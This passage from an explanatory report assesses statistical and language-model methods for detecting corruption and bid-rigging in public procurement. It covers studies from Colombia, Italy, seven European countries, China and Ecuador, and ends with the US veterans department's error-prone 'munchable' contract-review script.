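Sanctions are a more direct sign of corruption than overruns, but they are scarce and depend on where investigators look. Overruns are common and can be identified without an investigation, but a contract can run over because of bad weather, poor planning or a change in what the city needs. The VigIA paper cites an Italian study that attributed 83% of the waste in public purchasing to inefficiency rather than deliberate abuse. A corrupt contract can also finish on time and on budget if the price was too high from the start.

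In an earlier Colombian study, *Preventing rather than Punishing*, Gallego, Rivero and Martínez (2018) tried both kinds of target on the same 2.24 million contracts from 2011 to 2015. They compared lasso (a form of logistic regression), a single decision tree and gradient boosting. Boosting did slightly better than lasso, and the single tree did worst.

| Target | Contracts | Share | Area under ROC curve |
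|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier on a blacklist kept by the chambers of commerce | 23,579 | 1.1% | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Supplier sanctioned by the Controller General | 38,758 | 1.7% | 0.80 to 0.81 |
| Contract extended in time or money | 251,487 | 11.2% | 0.78 to 0.80 |

The order reversed when the researchers measured precision and recall. Extensions became the easiest target to predict and the blacklist the hardest, partly because extended contracts are about ten times as common as contracts with blacklisted suppliers, which raises precision for extensions.

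The first two labels apply to suppliers, as in Mexico, and the researchers split the contracts at random, so the same leak could have raised those scores. The risk is smaller because they sampled only 200,000 contracts, which left fewer from each supplier. Extensions apply to individual contracts, so the model could gain less by recognising a company.

The contract's budget and planned length were the best predictors of extensions. Budget was also among the best predictors of blacklisting, perhaps because large contracts attract more attention. Data on each municipality's economy and politics added little. Some models also used how close the contract was to a presidential election.

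Gallego and colleagues expect corrupt officials to adapt if agencies start using such models, and they warn that the worst offenders may withhold data. They propose an experiment in which an anti-corruption agency uses its usual methods to choose some contracts to audit and risk scores to choose others, to see which audits uncover more wrongdoing.

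## Testing red flags against outside evidence in Italy and seven other European countries

Red flags need testing against evidence from outside the procurement records, not only against single bidding. Two European studies did this, one using police investigations in Italy and the other using cartel rulings in seven other countries. Both compared several classical methods but didn't test a language model.

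### Italian roadworks and police investigations

Decarolis and Giorgiantonio (2022), in *Corruption red flags in public procurement*, studied roadwork contracts that municipalities and counties in seven Italian regions awarded between 2009 and 2015. They used confidential police data to label a contract as risky if the police had ever investigated an owner or top manager of the winning firm for corruption, abuse of power or violations in public auctions. About 15% of the contracts went to such firms.

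An investigation is usually stronger evidence than a rumour, though it does not prove guilt. Typically, another firm makes an allegation, and the police spend about two weeks checking whether it is reasonable before opening a case. Convictions would be firmer evidence, but only 1% to 2% of the contracts went to firms involved in a corruption case that ended in a conviction at Italy's highest court.

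The police label is almost uncorrelated with cost overruns (0.001) and delays (−0.013). This evidence is inconclusive because overruns and delays were recorded for fewer than half of the contracts, but it is a reason not to treat models like Bogotá's as corruption detectors.

Like the Mexican sanctions, the Italian label applies to a firm, not a contract. Large firms may also have more owners and managers, which would make it more likely that one of them has been investigated.

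The study used two overlapping datasets.

| | Main data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Italy's anti-corruption authority, ANAC | Telemat, a company that sells tender documents |
| Contracts | 12,786 | 3,553 |
| Red flags | 12 | The same 12 and 20 more |
| Average maximum price | €266,000 | €455,000 |

The 12 standard flags come from information that buyers report to ANAC, such as the purchasing method, the deadline and whether the buyer declared an emergency. The other 20 come from tender documents that people and text-analysis programs analyzed. Two people scored each document that needed human judgment, and legal experts settled disagreements. The paper's main regressions include eight flags for the first dataset and 25 for the second.

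Some of the new flags came from court judgments. In a case near Naples, firms had to visit the worksite before bidding, so an official learned which ones were interested. The official passed their names to the Casalesi, a Camorra clan, which could then pressure the firms not to bid. The researchers therefore recorded whether a site visit was compulsory and how many hours were available for it.

### Which flags predicted an investigated winner

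Decarolis and Giorgiantonio conclude that the most closely watched flags are either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with corruption risk. Their main example is urgency, which lets a buyer use a faster procedure with less competition. Contracts with this flag were less likely to go to an investigated firm.

An earlier version of the paper, Decarolis and Giorgiantonio (2020), gives the effects on a scale that is easier to read. The table shows how much each of four standard flags changes the chance that the winner was investigated in the verification data, holding the other standard flags constant. The intervals are based on the paper's standard errors.

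| Flag | Share of contracts | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared urgency | 1% | −7.4 | −22 to +8 |
| Deadline below legal minimum | 11% | +7.7 | +2 to +14 |
| Award based on quality as well as price | 8% | +4.2 | −2 to +11 |
| Negotiated without a published call | 13% | +2.0 | −4 to +8 |

Urgency is so rare that its effect could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. The estimate was also negative in the larger dataset, but again not statistically significant. The only significant flag there was an award based on quality as well as price. It raised the risk by about 3 points, but was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Officials have more discretion in such awards because they have to score each bid's quality.

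The paper's other example of a surprising result is the number of days a tender stayed open. In the larger dataset, tenders that stayed open longer had slightly lower risk, which is consistent with the usual short-notice flag. In the smaller dataset, the relationship was reversed. Neither result was significant.

The results for the additional flags were not much clearer. In linear regression, two flags for restrictions on subcontracting had large and highly significant effects, of −19 and +20 points. Effects of similar size and opposite sign often mean that two columns largely duplicate each other. Lasso, a form of regression that removes weak or redundant columns, reduced both effects to almost zero. The text also reports lower risk when firms had more time for site visits, but the coefficients in the paper's table are positive and not significant.

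### Do officials avoid the flags they know about?

Decarolis and Giorgiantonio suggest that corrupt officials know what ANAC monitors and avoid it. An official who wants to favour a firm would not declare a false emergency if that might attract an inspection. Scheduling a site visit at an inconvenient hour could keep rivals away just as well, and it would not appear in ANAC's database.

The results poorly fit the plausible explanation that officials were avoiding the flags ANAC watches. If they were, those flags should predict little and the unwatched ones should do better. Yet illegally short deadlines and quality-based awards, both visible to ANAC, had some of the clearest links to risk. Adding the unwatched flags raised linear regression's F1 only from 0.258 to 0.260.

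The paper's footnotes weaken the explanation further. Experts in the field told the researchers that investigators did not target any particular indicators. Changes to the law during the study also raised the limit below which buyers could negotiate a contract without claiming urgency, in stages from €200,000 to €1 million. Officials therefore had less reason to claim urgency, whether or not they were corrupt.

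Two other explanations are possible. Many urgent contracts may have been for real emergencies, such as a road damaged by a landslide. Police investigations also typically begin with a complaint from another firm, so a procedure that excludes most rivals may produce fewer complaints. Urgent contracts could then look safe in police data even if officials abused the procedure.

A better test would compare how officials used a flagged practice before and after they learned that ANAC was monitoring it. If urgent contracts became rarer and site visits more restrictive soon afterwards, avoidance would be a much more convincing explanation.

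Avoiding a flag can also cost an official money, which may explain why some flags still work even though they are monitored. Suppose an official will receive a €20,000 bribe if a favoured firm wins. The firm has a 90% chance of winning under quality scoring and a 50% chance if only price counts, so switching to price-only scoring costs the official €8,000 on average. If getting caught would cost €200,000, the official gains from switching only if it lowers the chance of getting caught by more than 4 percentage points. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio make the same argument without the numbers.

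They recommend limiting access to information about which features an authority monitors. But secrecy would make scores harder to challenge, as with DOZORRO in Ukraine. Auditing some contracts at random would also make detection harder to avoid, without requiring a secret formula.

### Why the random forest looks so accurate

The study compared linear regression, lasso, ridge regression (which shrinks weak effects without removing them) and a random forest. It did not test boosting. The table shows the four models' F1 scores.

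| Method | Main data, 8 flags | Verification data, 8 flags | Verification data, 25 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.264 | 0.258 | 0.260 |
| Lasso | 0.263 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Ridge regression | 0.261 | 0.251 | 0.254 |
| Random forest | 0.597 | 0.882 | 0.953 |

The forest's score of 0.953 combines a precision of 100% with a recall of 91%. These figures probably measure how well the forest reproduces the labels it was trained on. Each tree is trained on a random sample that has about a 63% chance of including any given contract. The trees in this study were grown to full size, so a tree can usually place each contract in its sample in a separate leaf with the correct label. In a forest of 100 trees, about 63 would reproduce a given contract's label and could outvote the rest, even if the flags were random numbers.

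Memorisation would also explain why the forest improved with more flags. Many contracts share the same combination of eight flags, so a tree cannot separate them. The 25 flags include the number of pages and words in the tender document, which are nearly unique to each contract and can identify it.

Decarolis and Giorgiantonio describe out-of-bag error, which is a fair way to score a forest because it tests each contract using only the trees that were not trained on it. Their accuracy table does not appear to use this method, and they acknowledge that forests tend to "fit very well in sample".

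The regression models predicted almost nothing. The paper states that lasso and ridge halved linear regression's error, but it compares two different measures. The 0.126 given for lasso and ridge is the mean squared error, while the 0.355 given for linear regression is its square root. Squaring 0.355 gives 0.126, so all three models had about the same error. Giving every contract the same 15% risk would produce a mean squared error of about 0.128.

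Even the low F1 scores are uncertain. According to the paper, linear regression missed investigated firms on 17% of all contracts in the main data, which is impossible if only 15% of contracts went to such firms. The study therefore gives no reliable evidence that a forest beats regression on these contracts, or that the extra flags improved either model.

### How a cartel shows up in the bids

Corruption usually needs an official's help, but firms can rig bids without the buyer knowing. They agree in advance who will win, and the others either stay away or submit deliberately high "cover" bids. A cartel screen is a statistic that tends to change when firms do this. Here are two invented tenders for the same work, which the buyer estimated at €112,000:

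| | Competitive | Rigged |
|---|---|---|
| Bids (€ thousand) | 90, 96, 103, 111 | 110, 116, 117, 118 |
| Standard deviation ÷ average bid | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| Gap between two lowest bids ÷ standard deviation of losing bids | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Winning bid ÷ estimate | 0.80 | 0.98 |

In the rigged tender, the cover bids are close together because they do not reflect each firm's own costs. They are also far enough above the winning bid that the chosen firm cannot lose by accident. The price is close to the buyer's estimate because no firm had to offer a discount.

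An honest bidder can hide this pattern. If a fifth firm from outside the cartel bids €130,000 in the rigged tender, the first screen doubles to 6.2%. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) addresses this problem. One solution is to calculate the screens for every subgroup of bidders, including the four cartel members alone. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) report in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* that this improved accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points.

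Most official datasets do not include the prices of losing bids, so an agency often cannot calculate the first two screens at all.

### 73 cartels in seven countries

Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025), in *Public procurement cartels*, tested what ordinary public data can reveal about cartels. They collected official rulings on 73 cartels in Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden, and matched the companies to contracts from 2004 to 2021. Their screens include the price relative to the estimate, the number of bids, subcontracting, joint bids, and how many buyers and markets a company served.

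Another screen examines the first digits of contract prices. In many natural collections of numbers, the share that start with digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30.1% start with 1 and 4.6% with 9. If 20.1% of a market's prices started with 1 and 14.6% with 9, and the other digits matched the law, the average absolute deviation over the nine digits would be 0.2/9, or about 0.022. Larger deviations may suggest that firms invented their prices, though buyers who keep contracts just below a legal threshold could also cause them.

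Predicted cartel risk was high when a company's tenders attracted very few bids, as might happen if cartel members stay away, and even higher when they attracted very many, which fits a cartel that submits cover bids. The choice of algorithm might matter here because logistic regression with a single weight for the number of bids can only predict that risk always rises or always falls as bids increase. A decision tree can split on the number of bids twice and flag both very low and very high values.

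Fazekas and colleagues labeled all 6,548 contracts that the convicted companies won during the cartel period as rigged. For comparison, they used 9,068 contracts that the same companies won after the cartel ended. Using the same companies in both groups reduces the risk that a model merely learns which kinds of company get caught.

The comparison is also imperfect because some contracts from the cartel period may have been honest, and some firms may have kept colluding afterwards. The clean contracts are also later than the rigged ones, so a change in the market or in how officials recorded data could be mistaken for an effect of the cartel ending. The researchers left out contracts from before each cartel's official start because the start dates were less reliable.

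### How well the models carry over

Fazekas and colleagues tested the models in three ways. The easiest test used other contracts from cartels that were also in the training data. The second held out whole cartels, and the third held out a whole country. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the area under the ROC curve.

| Model | Known cartels | New cartels | New country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.6%, 0.73 | 71.0%, 0.59 | 71.4%, 0.54 |
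| Random forest | 84.0%, 0.90 | 71.6%, 0.66 | 69.2%, 0.58 |
| Gradient boosting | 82.4%, 0.90 | 72.2%, 0.71 | 71.4%, 0.60 |
| Ensemble of five models | 81.9%, 0.90 | 71.0%, 0.68 | 70.3%, 0.60 |

The random forest did best on known cartels, where it also raised the fewest false alarms, while boosting did best on new cartels. In a new country, none of the models ranked contracts much better than chance.

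The accuracy of around 70% in a new country is only slightly higher than the 68% that would come from always choosing the more common label in each country. Calling every contract clean would give 63%. Both baselines are averages that count each country equally. Clean contracts make up 90% of the labelled contracts in France and 84% in Latvia.

Adding contracts from before the cartels, labelled as clean, raised the forest's accuracy in a new country from 69% to 75%. But this also made clean contracts more common, so part of the increase may come from an easier test. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of German railway contracts, advises using algorithms trained on other countries' data "only with great reluctance".

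The first test is still useful to a competition authority that has found one cartel and wants to know which other contracts the cartel rigged. The researchers kept each company's contracts from the same year together, in either training or testing, but the model could learn from the same company's contracts in other years. When they trained and tested on a single cartel, accuracy rose to between 93% and 97%. Earlier research usually uses this setup, but high accuracy in it is weak evidence that a model can find a cartel nobody suspects.

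Fazekas and colleagues also used the random forest to score about 3.3 million contracts. A third of them received a cartel probability above 64%, and the researchers conclude that about a third of contracts went to firms engaged in potentially collusive behaviour. The scores are weak evidence for this because the model may largely be reproducing the share of rigged contracts in its training data. Rigged contracts make up 42% of the labelled data, and the average score across all 3.3 million was 44%.

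The forest's precision was 80% in one test, but it would be about 24% if 5% of all contracts were rigged and its recall and false-flag rate stayed the same.

### A better algorithm or a better indicator?

Replacing logistic regression with a random forest raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on known cartels but only 0.6 on new ones, and lowered it by 2.2 points in a new country. Boosting was more useful than its accuracy suggests, because it raised the area under the curve on new cartels from 0.59 to 0.71, which would help an investigator working down a ranked list. The random forest was the best model only when the test included known cartels, so an agency searching for new ones would have chosen the wrong model by relying on that test.

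The choice of indicators also affected the results. Logistic regression with only the economic sector and the company's size explained between 8% and 14% of the variation in the labels, and adding the screens raised this to 27%. In another test on known cartels, removing information available before the bidding, such as the type of product, reduced accuracy from 84% to between 74% and 78%. That loss is about as large as the gain from using a forest instead of logistic regression. Part of the loss may be because the model had learned which sectors had convicted cartels, which would not help it detect a cartel in a new sector.

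Imhof and colleagues obtained better results across markets by changing both the algorithm and the information it used. Their neural network connects tenders that had similar bidders and lets each tender's screens influence the scores of the others. The strength of a connection depends partly on this formula:

similarity = bidders in both tenders / bidders in either tender

If firms A, B, C and D bid for one contract and A, B, C and E for another, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The connection is also stronger when the tenders are close together in time. So a cartel that looks competitive in one tender may still score highly because of what the same firms did in others.

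Across 12 markets, the network was 84% accurate when tested on markets left out of its training, about 10 percentage points better than an ensemble of older methods. The ensemble classified each tender separately, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the neural network from the effect of using data on which firms bid together. Giving boosted trees the average screens of similar tenders as inputs would help separate the two.

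The network performed poorly on the US milk market, where collusion had not noticeably changed the pattern of bids. A more complex algorithm could not make up for screens that contained no signal. In Italy, new flags did not measurably improve the regression models, so collecting more indicators is also not enough unless they measure something that changes when firms or officials cheat.

For cartels, the most obvious missing information is the full set of bids. *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* (Halvorson, 2026), a US guide for practitioners published in November, recommends that agencies keep bid-level data and use screening to decide where to look. It cites the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who found signs of cover bidding in at least a third of the highway contracts examined, at a cost of about $1.19 billion. The agencies already held the data. Practitioners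 told Halvorson that fragmented data and unclear responsibility were bigger obstacles than technology. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, similarly argues in *Rigged bids real costs* that screening tools need access to the right data at scale.

Agencies can start screening firms without detailed bid data. In a Brazilian working paper, Genicolo-Martins first ranks firms using only records of who won contracts, then applies detailed bid analysis to those near the top. The ranking reduced the bid data to examine by 83% and still included 131 of 193 firms that had bid alongside cartel defendants and appeared in decided cases. The other 62 would have been excluded before the bid analysis could detect them.

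## When the evidence is in documents: China and Ecuador

Most of the models discussed so far use numbers, codes and records of who bid and who won. Procurement tables usually leave out the text of buyers' specifications, firms' bids and suppliers' complaints, with a few exceptions, such as the flags that the Italian researchers took from tender documents. Language models should therefore have the most to add with these documents. Chinese authorities now screen bid documents on a large scale, and researchers in Ecuador have built a detector for accusations in suppliers' comments.

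### What the Chinese systems compute

Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, uses a system called the public resource trading large model to screen bid documents. According to the journalist 吕 (2026), in *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜*, it had screened more than 200,000 documents by June 2026 and helped police solve 324 cases of collusive bidding. A Shanghai platform that began trials in May has rechecked 12,000 past construction projects. "Large model" in Chinese usually means a large language model or a similar system, but the name does not show that a language model found the 324 cases.

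Wang Conghu, a Renmin University professor who studies these systems, says in 凤凰网's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026) that some places use big-data models and others use generative AI. Some of the signs these systems look for require more reading than others.

| Sign | Calculation | Does it need a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Two bids made on the same computer | Match identification codes | No |
| Copied paragraphs or spelling mistakes | Count shared wording | Not unless firms reword the text |
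| Firms that often bid together, with one usually winning | Count past bids and wins | No |
| An expert who favours one firm | Compare scores | No |
| A specification tailored to one firm | Judge whether the buyer needs each requirement | Often |

Several recent cases needed only the first two calculations. In Jiujiang, two bidders' files carried the same machine code, and officials fined the firms and their legal representatives a total of 105,000 yuan, as 九江发布's *串通投标、弄虚作假 九江公布一批招标投标领域违法违规典型案例* (2026) reports. In Anhui, two firms bidding for a road project prepared their prices with the same software licence key, according to 凤凰网安徽's *公路水运工程建设招投标违法违规，安徽省交通运输厅通报！* (2026). In Wuhu, two bids to supply a college contained long identical passages in their after-sales plans, including the same typos. The city's finance bureau declared both bids invalid, as 凤凰网安徽's *投标文件段落内容雷同甚至错别字都一致！安徽两家公司被行政处理*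 (2026) reports.

Anhui's current campaign covers every construction project since 2021. 安徽新闻网's *亮剑招投标乱象！安徽多部门联合启动专项治理！* (2026) lists a trading large model and two other digital systems, which together look for related companies, unusual win rates, groups that keep bidding together and biased experts. The article doesn't specify which system does which job. Anhui also uses a model to detect tailored tender documents. China's customs authority splits the work among 65 screening models, according to 中国新闻周刊's *整治招投标领域腐败，中央纪委出手了* (2026).

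*广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”* (陈, 2026) describes a clearer division in Guangzhou. One tool, part of a system built around a large model, reads a tender document before publication and runs 137 checks for unlawful or exclusionary terms. It takes a few minutes, compared with several hours for a person, and has reviewed 4,100 projects. A separate data platform applies more than 80 risk indicators, such as unusual prices, and has analysed over 138,000 projects across the province, more than 30 times as many as the document reader.

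### From copied text to a column

Copied text can become an ordinary column in a table. Suppose Northvale District, the invented buyer from earlier, asks three firms how they would maintain a snowplough.

- Firm A: "Our technicians will recieve each fault report within two hours"
- Firm B: "Our technicians will recieve each fault report within four hours"
- Firm C: "We repair every fault by the next working day"

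A program splits each sentence into overlapping three-word sequences, then scores each pair of bids as in the earlier name matching, but using sequences instead of words. A and B have eight sequences each and share six, so there are ten distinct sequences and the similarity is 6/10, or 0.6. The program can then add a row for each pair of bidders.

| Pair | Text similarity | Shared misspellings | Price difference |
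|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8% |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 8% |

With enough labelled pairs of bids, a boosted-tree model can learn how combinations of columns affect the risk. High similarity may be harmless if both firms copied the buyer's wording, so the model might raise the risk score only when the bids also share a misspelling. An auditor can check the result by comparing the two documents.

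Standard templates make such checks harder, because honest bids written on the same form will share more text. A program that compares bids should remove the standard wording first. Zhejiang province merged 26 bidding platforms into one in October 2026, and bidders there now fill in a structured form. The form cuts the time to prepare a bid from two days to one hour, according to 王 and 郑 (2026), in *26个小平台合一， 浙江上线省统一招投标交易平台*. It also makes screening easier, because each answer arrives in its own field and nobody has to extract it from a document.

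A language model becomes more useful when firms reword their bids. If B had written "Staff respond to breakdowns in under four hours", the similarity would fall to zero, although a language model could still recognise the same promise. But C might honestly make that promise too, so a column for similar meaning would probably raise more false alarms than one for shared misspellings. An agency would have to test that column on known cases.

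### No false-alarm rates

The published accounts give no false-alarm rate for Hefei or Shanghai, and one cannot be calculated from the 324 cases because the number of alerts is not public. If each case involved three bid documents, the system would have helped to identify 972. Its precision would be 97% if it had flagged 1,000 documents and under 10% if it had flagged 10,000. Police may also have already opened some of the 324 cases for other reasons.

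陈 reports an accuracy of 95% for Guangzhou's document reader but does not define it. It could mean about seven mistakes per document, if it applies to each of the 137 checks, or a mistake in one document in 20, if it applies to whole documents. The commentary *招投标倒查13年，问责大潮来了* (马江博说趋势, 2026) cites national figures of 62,000 tender documents checked with AI by the end of 2025 and 36,000 violations corrected. The corrections suggest that the tools find real problems, but many of the violations may be routine errors unrelated to favouritism.

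### Jiangshan: a lead from the scores

In the best-documented Chinese case, the first evidence was numerical. Anti-corruption investigators used a screening system to check the records of a project to install lighting in the city of Jiangshan, in Zhejiang, years after 26 firms had bid for it. The winner's qualifications were unremarkable, but the experts had given it a technical score far above average. The system issued warnings for unfair experts and bid-rigging.

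Neither 吕 nor 凤凰网 gives the formula, but a simple version would be

z = (score given − score expected from qualifications) / standard deviation of these gaps

If the score predicted from a firm's qualifications is 31 points, the experts award 39, and the standard deviation is 2, then z is 4. The cut-off has to allow for the number of bidders, because the firm with the luckiest score is also more likely to win. Among 26 equally qualified firms, the highest z would average about 2 by chance alone, if the gaps follow a normal distribution. With a cut-off of 3, about 3.5% of honest tenders of this size would contain at least one flagged firm, or roughly 410 in a review of 12,000. A cut-off of 4 would reduce that to about 10 but miss smaller favours.

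The investigators used the scores to trace the people involved. They found that the winning firm's owner had sought help from the person in charge of the tender through a local official named Feng Jiang, and had paid 500,000 yuan. They also found that someone had influenced the experts. They then used the system to recheck other projects that Feng and the other suspects had worked on. In one from 2020, Feng had written the specifications to fit a particular firm's product and received more than 200,000 yuan. In November 2025 a court sentenced Feng to two and a half years in prison for taking bribes.

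The 2020 project involved a tailored specification, the kind of evidence a language model might detect by reading. Investigators found it through Feng's connection to the first case. A tool that compares specifications with products on the market might have found it sooner, but might also have flagged many buyers with good reasons for their requirements.

凤凰网 describes another case that could also be detected using only numbers and a few matching fields. In Wugang, a state-owned company divided work on the side lanes of one road into two contracts, worth 3.25 million and 2.77 million yuan. Each was below the 4 million yuan threshold for compulsory open tender, but together they came to 6.02 million. A screening model flagged the pair, and officials found that the buyer, location, type of work and source of funds were the same. Three people, including the company's chairman and general manager,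 are now under investigation. The model could detect the split because its data included both contracts, whereas the EU's TED website is missing small contracts.

Both are successes that the authorities chose to publicise, so they do not show how many other alerts led nowhere. Wang stresses that an alert is a lead, not evidence, and that a system should state the basis for each alert, such as an unusual price or a shared owner. Investigators still have to question people, obtain documents and trace payments. It is easier for them to start from "this score is 8 points above expectation" than from a language model's general statement that a bid looks suspicious.

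### Ecuador: finding accusations in comments

Suppliers in Ecuador can post questions and comments on the national procurement portal before a contract is awarded, and some accuse the buyer of favouring a competitor. *A Cascaded Unsupervised–Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (Torres, Riofrío and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for finding these accusations. Three people labelled 5,005 comments by majority vote. Angry complaints did not count as accusatory unless they alleged or strongly implied wrongdoing. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.72, and 143 comments (2.9%) were labelled accusatory.

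The system works in four stages.

1. Word2Vec, an older and much smaller method than a modern language model, gives each word 1,000 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The program averages them over all the words in a comment.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the comments into five groups.
3. The program keeps the group that most often contains five keywords, including the Spanish words for "corruption", "illegal" and "directed", the last meaning a tender steered to one firm.
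4. A random forest classifies the comments in that group.

The first stage turns each comment into a row with 1,000 columns, so the final classifier is a classical tabular model working on text. These columns are much harder to interpret than a count of shared misspellings, because no single column has a plain meaning.

Torres and colleagues also tried two newer language models, RoBERTa and a small version of LLaMA, in the first stage. The table shows the best result for each after clustering.

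| Source of the numbers | Comments in the group | Accusations in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, in the chosen system | 962 | 122 of 143 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 1,391 | 73 of 143 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 1,498 | 47 of 143 |

Word2Vec had an advantage because it was trained on about 93,000 comments from the same portal, with a program adapted to their misspellings and slang, while RoBERTa was trained mainly on English. Torres and colleagues used LLaMA only to produce numbers for clustering. They did not use it to judge whether a comment contained an accusation, the task that best suits a language model. The result shows that a small, specialised method can be enough for short, repetitive text, but it is weak evidence of how well a current language model would read the comments.

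### How many accusations the system misses

The paper's main result is a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.91, but that recall covers only the 122 accusations that reached the random forest. The clustering stage had already removed another 21, so the full system finds about 111 of 143, a recall of 0.78. The table converts the reported scores into approximate counts.

| Classifier | Accusations found | Accusations missed | False alarms |
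|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on the selected group | 111 | 32 | 21 |
| Support vector machine on the selected group | 107 | 36 | 69 |
| Naive Bayes on the selected group | 90 | 53 | 130 |
| Random forest on all comments | 136 | 7 | 98 |

Clustering saves a reviewer from reading 77 false alarms but loses 25 accusations. An agency might prefer to skip it, since reading 234 short comments takes little work and a missed accusation could be the only warning about a tender.

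All four versions used SMOTE, which creates artificial accusations by mixing the numbers of similar real ones. Without it, the forest's recall on the selected group falls from 0.91 to 0.48. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers created the artificial examples before or after setting aside the test comments. If they created them before, the scores would be too high, for the same reason as in Bogotá.

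The system was also run on 92,579 new, unlabelled comments and flagged 1,892 of them. The researchers read a random sample of the flagged comments and found that about 84% were flagged correctly. This is somewhat reassuring, but they do not report the sample's size, and they did not check unflagged comments for ones the system missed. They expect it to struggle with sarcasm and indirect accusations, which a language model may handle better.

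An accusation also doesn't prove corruption, because a supplier may complain just to delay a competitor. The number of accusatory comments on each tender could still be a useful column beside the bid count and the deadline. Torres and colleagues have not yet tested whether it predicts sanctions or overruns. Few neighbouring countries other than Chile and Costa Rica could copy the method quickly, because most publish suppliers' questions as PDFs or web pages that are hard to download in bulk.

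### The missing direct comparison

A search found no study that ran a language model and a tabular model on the same procurement records, though one may exist. The closest is a 2024 master's thesis by Núñez Alverca, which Torres and colleagues cite. Núñez Alverca prompted GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3.5 mini to classify comments from the same Ecuadorian portal. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.88 and 0.97, with high recall but very low precision.

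Those results may be largely compatible. If a language model caught 95% of the 143 accusations and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 4,862 comments, it would produce 136 correct flags and 486 false ones, a precision of 22%. A stricter cut-off might remove many of the false flags. The language models in the thesis are also several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

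A fair test would give the same contracts to three systems: boosted trees with the ordinary columns, boosted trees with text-derived columns added, and a language model with both the row and the documents. If adding the text-derived columns improved the trees' performance, the text would be worth using. If the language model beat the trees that had those columns, it would be detecting something the columns did not capture.

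Chinese authorities have penalised firms because their bids contained the same text or machine code. If those decisions were used as labels, a model could score very well just by checking for the same things, and its score would greatly overstate its ability to find cartels that write their bids separately.

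## Language models in contract decisions: the US veterans department and Albania

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for military veterans, received a language-model tool for finding contracts it could do without. The Chinese and Ecuadorian systems, by contrast, looked for signs of wrongdoing. Later in 2025 Albania gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and promised that it would rid public tenders of corruption. A search found no test comparing either the VA tool or Diella with a tabular method. But the VA tool is documented well enough to identify which of its errors a simpler method would have avoided.

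### How the "munchable" script worked

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, worked on the review at the VA. One of them, the software engineer Sahil Lavingia, started on 17 March and wrote the first version of the tool the next day with AI assistance. He had nearly 15 years of software experience but none in health care or government.

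The investigative newsroom ProPublica examined the tool in June 2025. Lavingia had already posted a version of the script on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints long extracts from the prompts with ProPublica's comments. The process had four steps.

1. The script cuts each contract to its first 10,000 characters, with the instruction `text[:10000]`.
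2. It sends this text to an OpenAI model and asks for ten facts, including the contract number, the vendor, the total value and the money still to be spent. The model should write "Not found" if a fact is missing.
3. A second prompt contains the same 10,000 characters and asks whether the contract is "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel.
4. Lavingia puts the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gives it to VA employees.

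ProPublica equates 10,000 characters with about 2,500 words, though in ordinary English they would be closer to 1,700. Either way, the model saw only the first few pages, which hold little more than summary information. OpenAI already sold models that accepted over 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA had under contract.

The second prompt judged contracts mainly by how close the work was to a patient.

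| Verdict | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Keep | Bedside nursing, medicines, wheelchairs, maintenance of critical medical equipment, safety audits |
| Cancel | Work "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care, diversity programmes, data management, recruitment, anything employees could easily do |
| Do not judge | Modifications to existing contracts |

Some of these instructions conflict. The prompt lists "healthcare technology management" among the services to cancel, but in hospitals this usually means looking after medical equipment, which the prompt elsewhere protects. It also lists "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services", which are the main tasks of a cancer registry. According to ProPublica, hospital staff warned about cancelled registry contracts. DOGE had marked one for immediate termination, but it is unclear whether the tool had selected it.

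Other instructions were too vague to apply. The prompt didn't define "core medical" services or explain how to recognise a consultant the VA needed. Its three clarifications "based on past analysis errors" were all instructions to cancel more contracts. Lavingia thought they came from a session in which a DOGE colleague had complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

### What the tool got wrong

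The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, including some worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica also found mistakes in the verdicts:

- The model marked a contract as munchable after writing "Not found" for every fact. It assumed that the work was administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital employees use to move patients safely.
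- It flagged several contracts for office internet service because the service was far removed from patient care and employees could probably provide it.
- It flagged many audits that the prompt had told it to keep. In one case it acknowledged that the work was essential for accurate medical records, then classified it as a "soft service".

More than 500 contracts were on the list because the model labeled the work as something employees could easily do. Lavingia later admitted that having employees do it could be impractical, since the VA had a hiring freeze at the time.

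These examples show that the tool was unreliable, but not what share of its flags were wrong. To measure its precision, people who knew the VA's work would have had to judge a random sample of the flagged contracts without seeing the model's verdicts. A second sample, of unflagged contracts, would have shown how many unnecessary ones it missed. Reviewing a few hundred contracts before anyone used the list would have been enough for a rough answer.

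### Would looking up the values have been enough?

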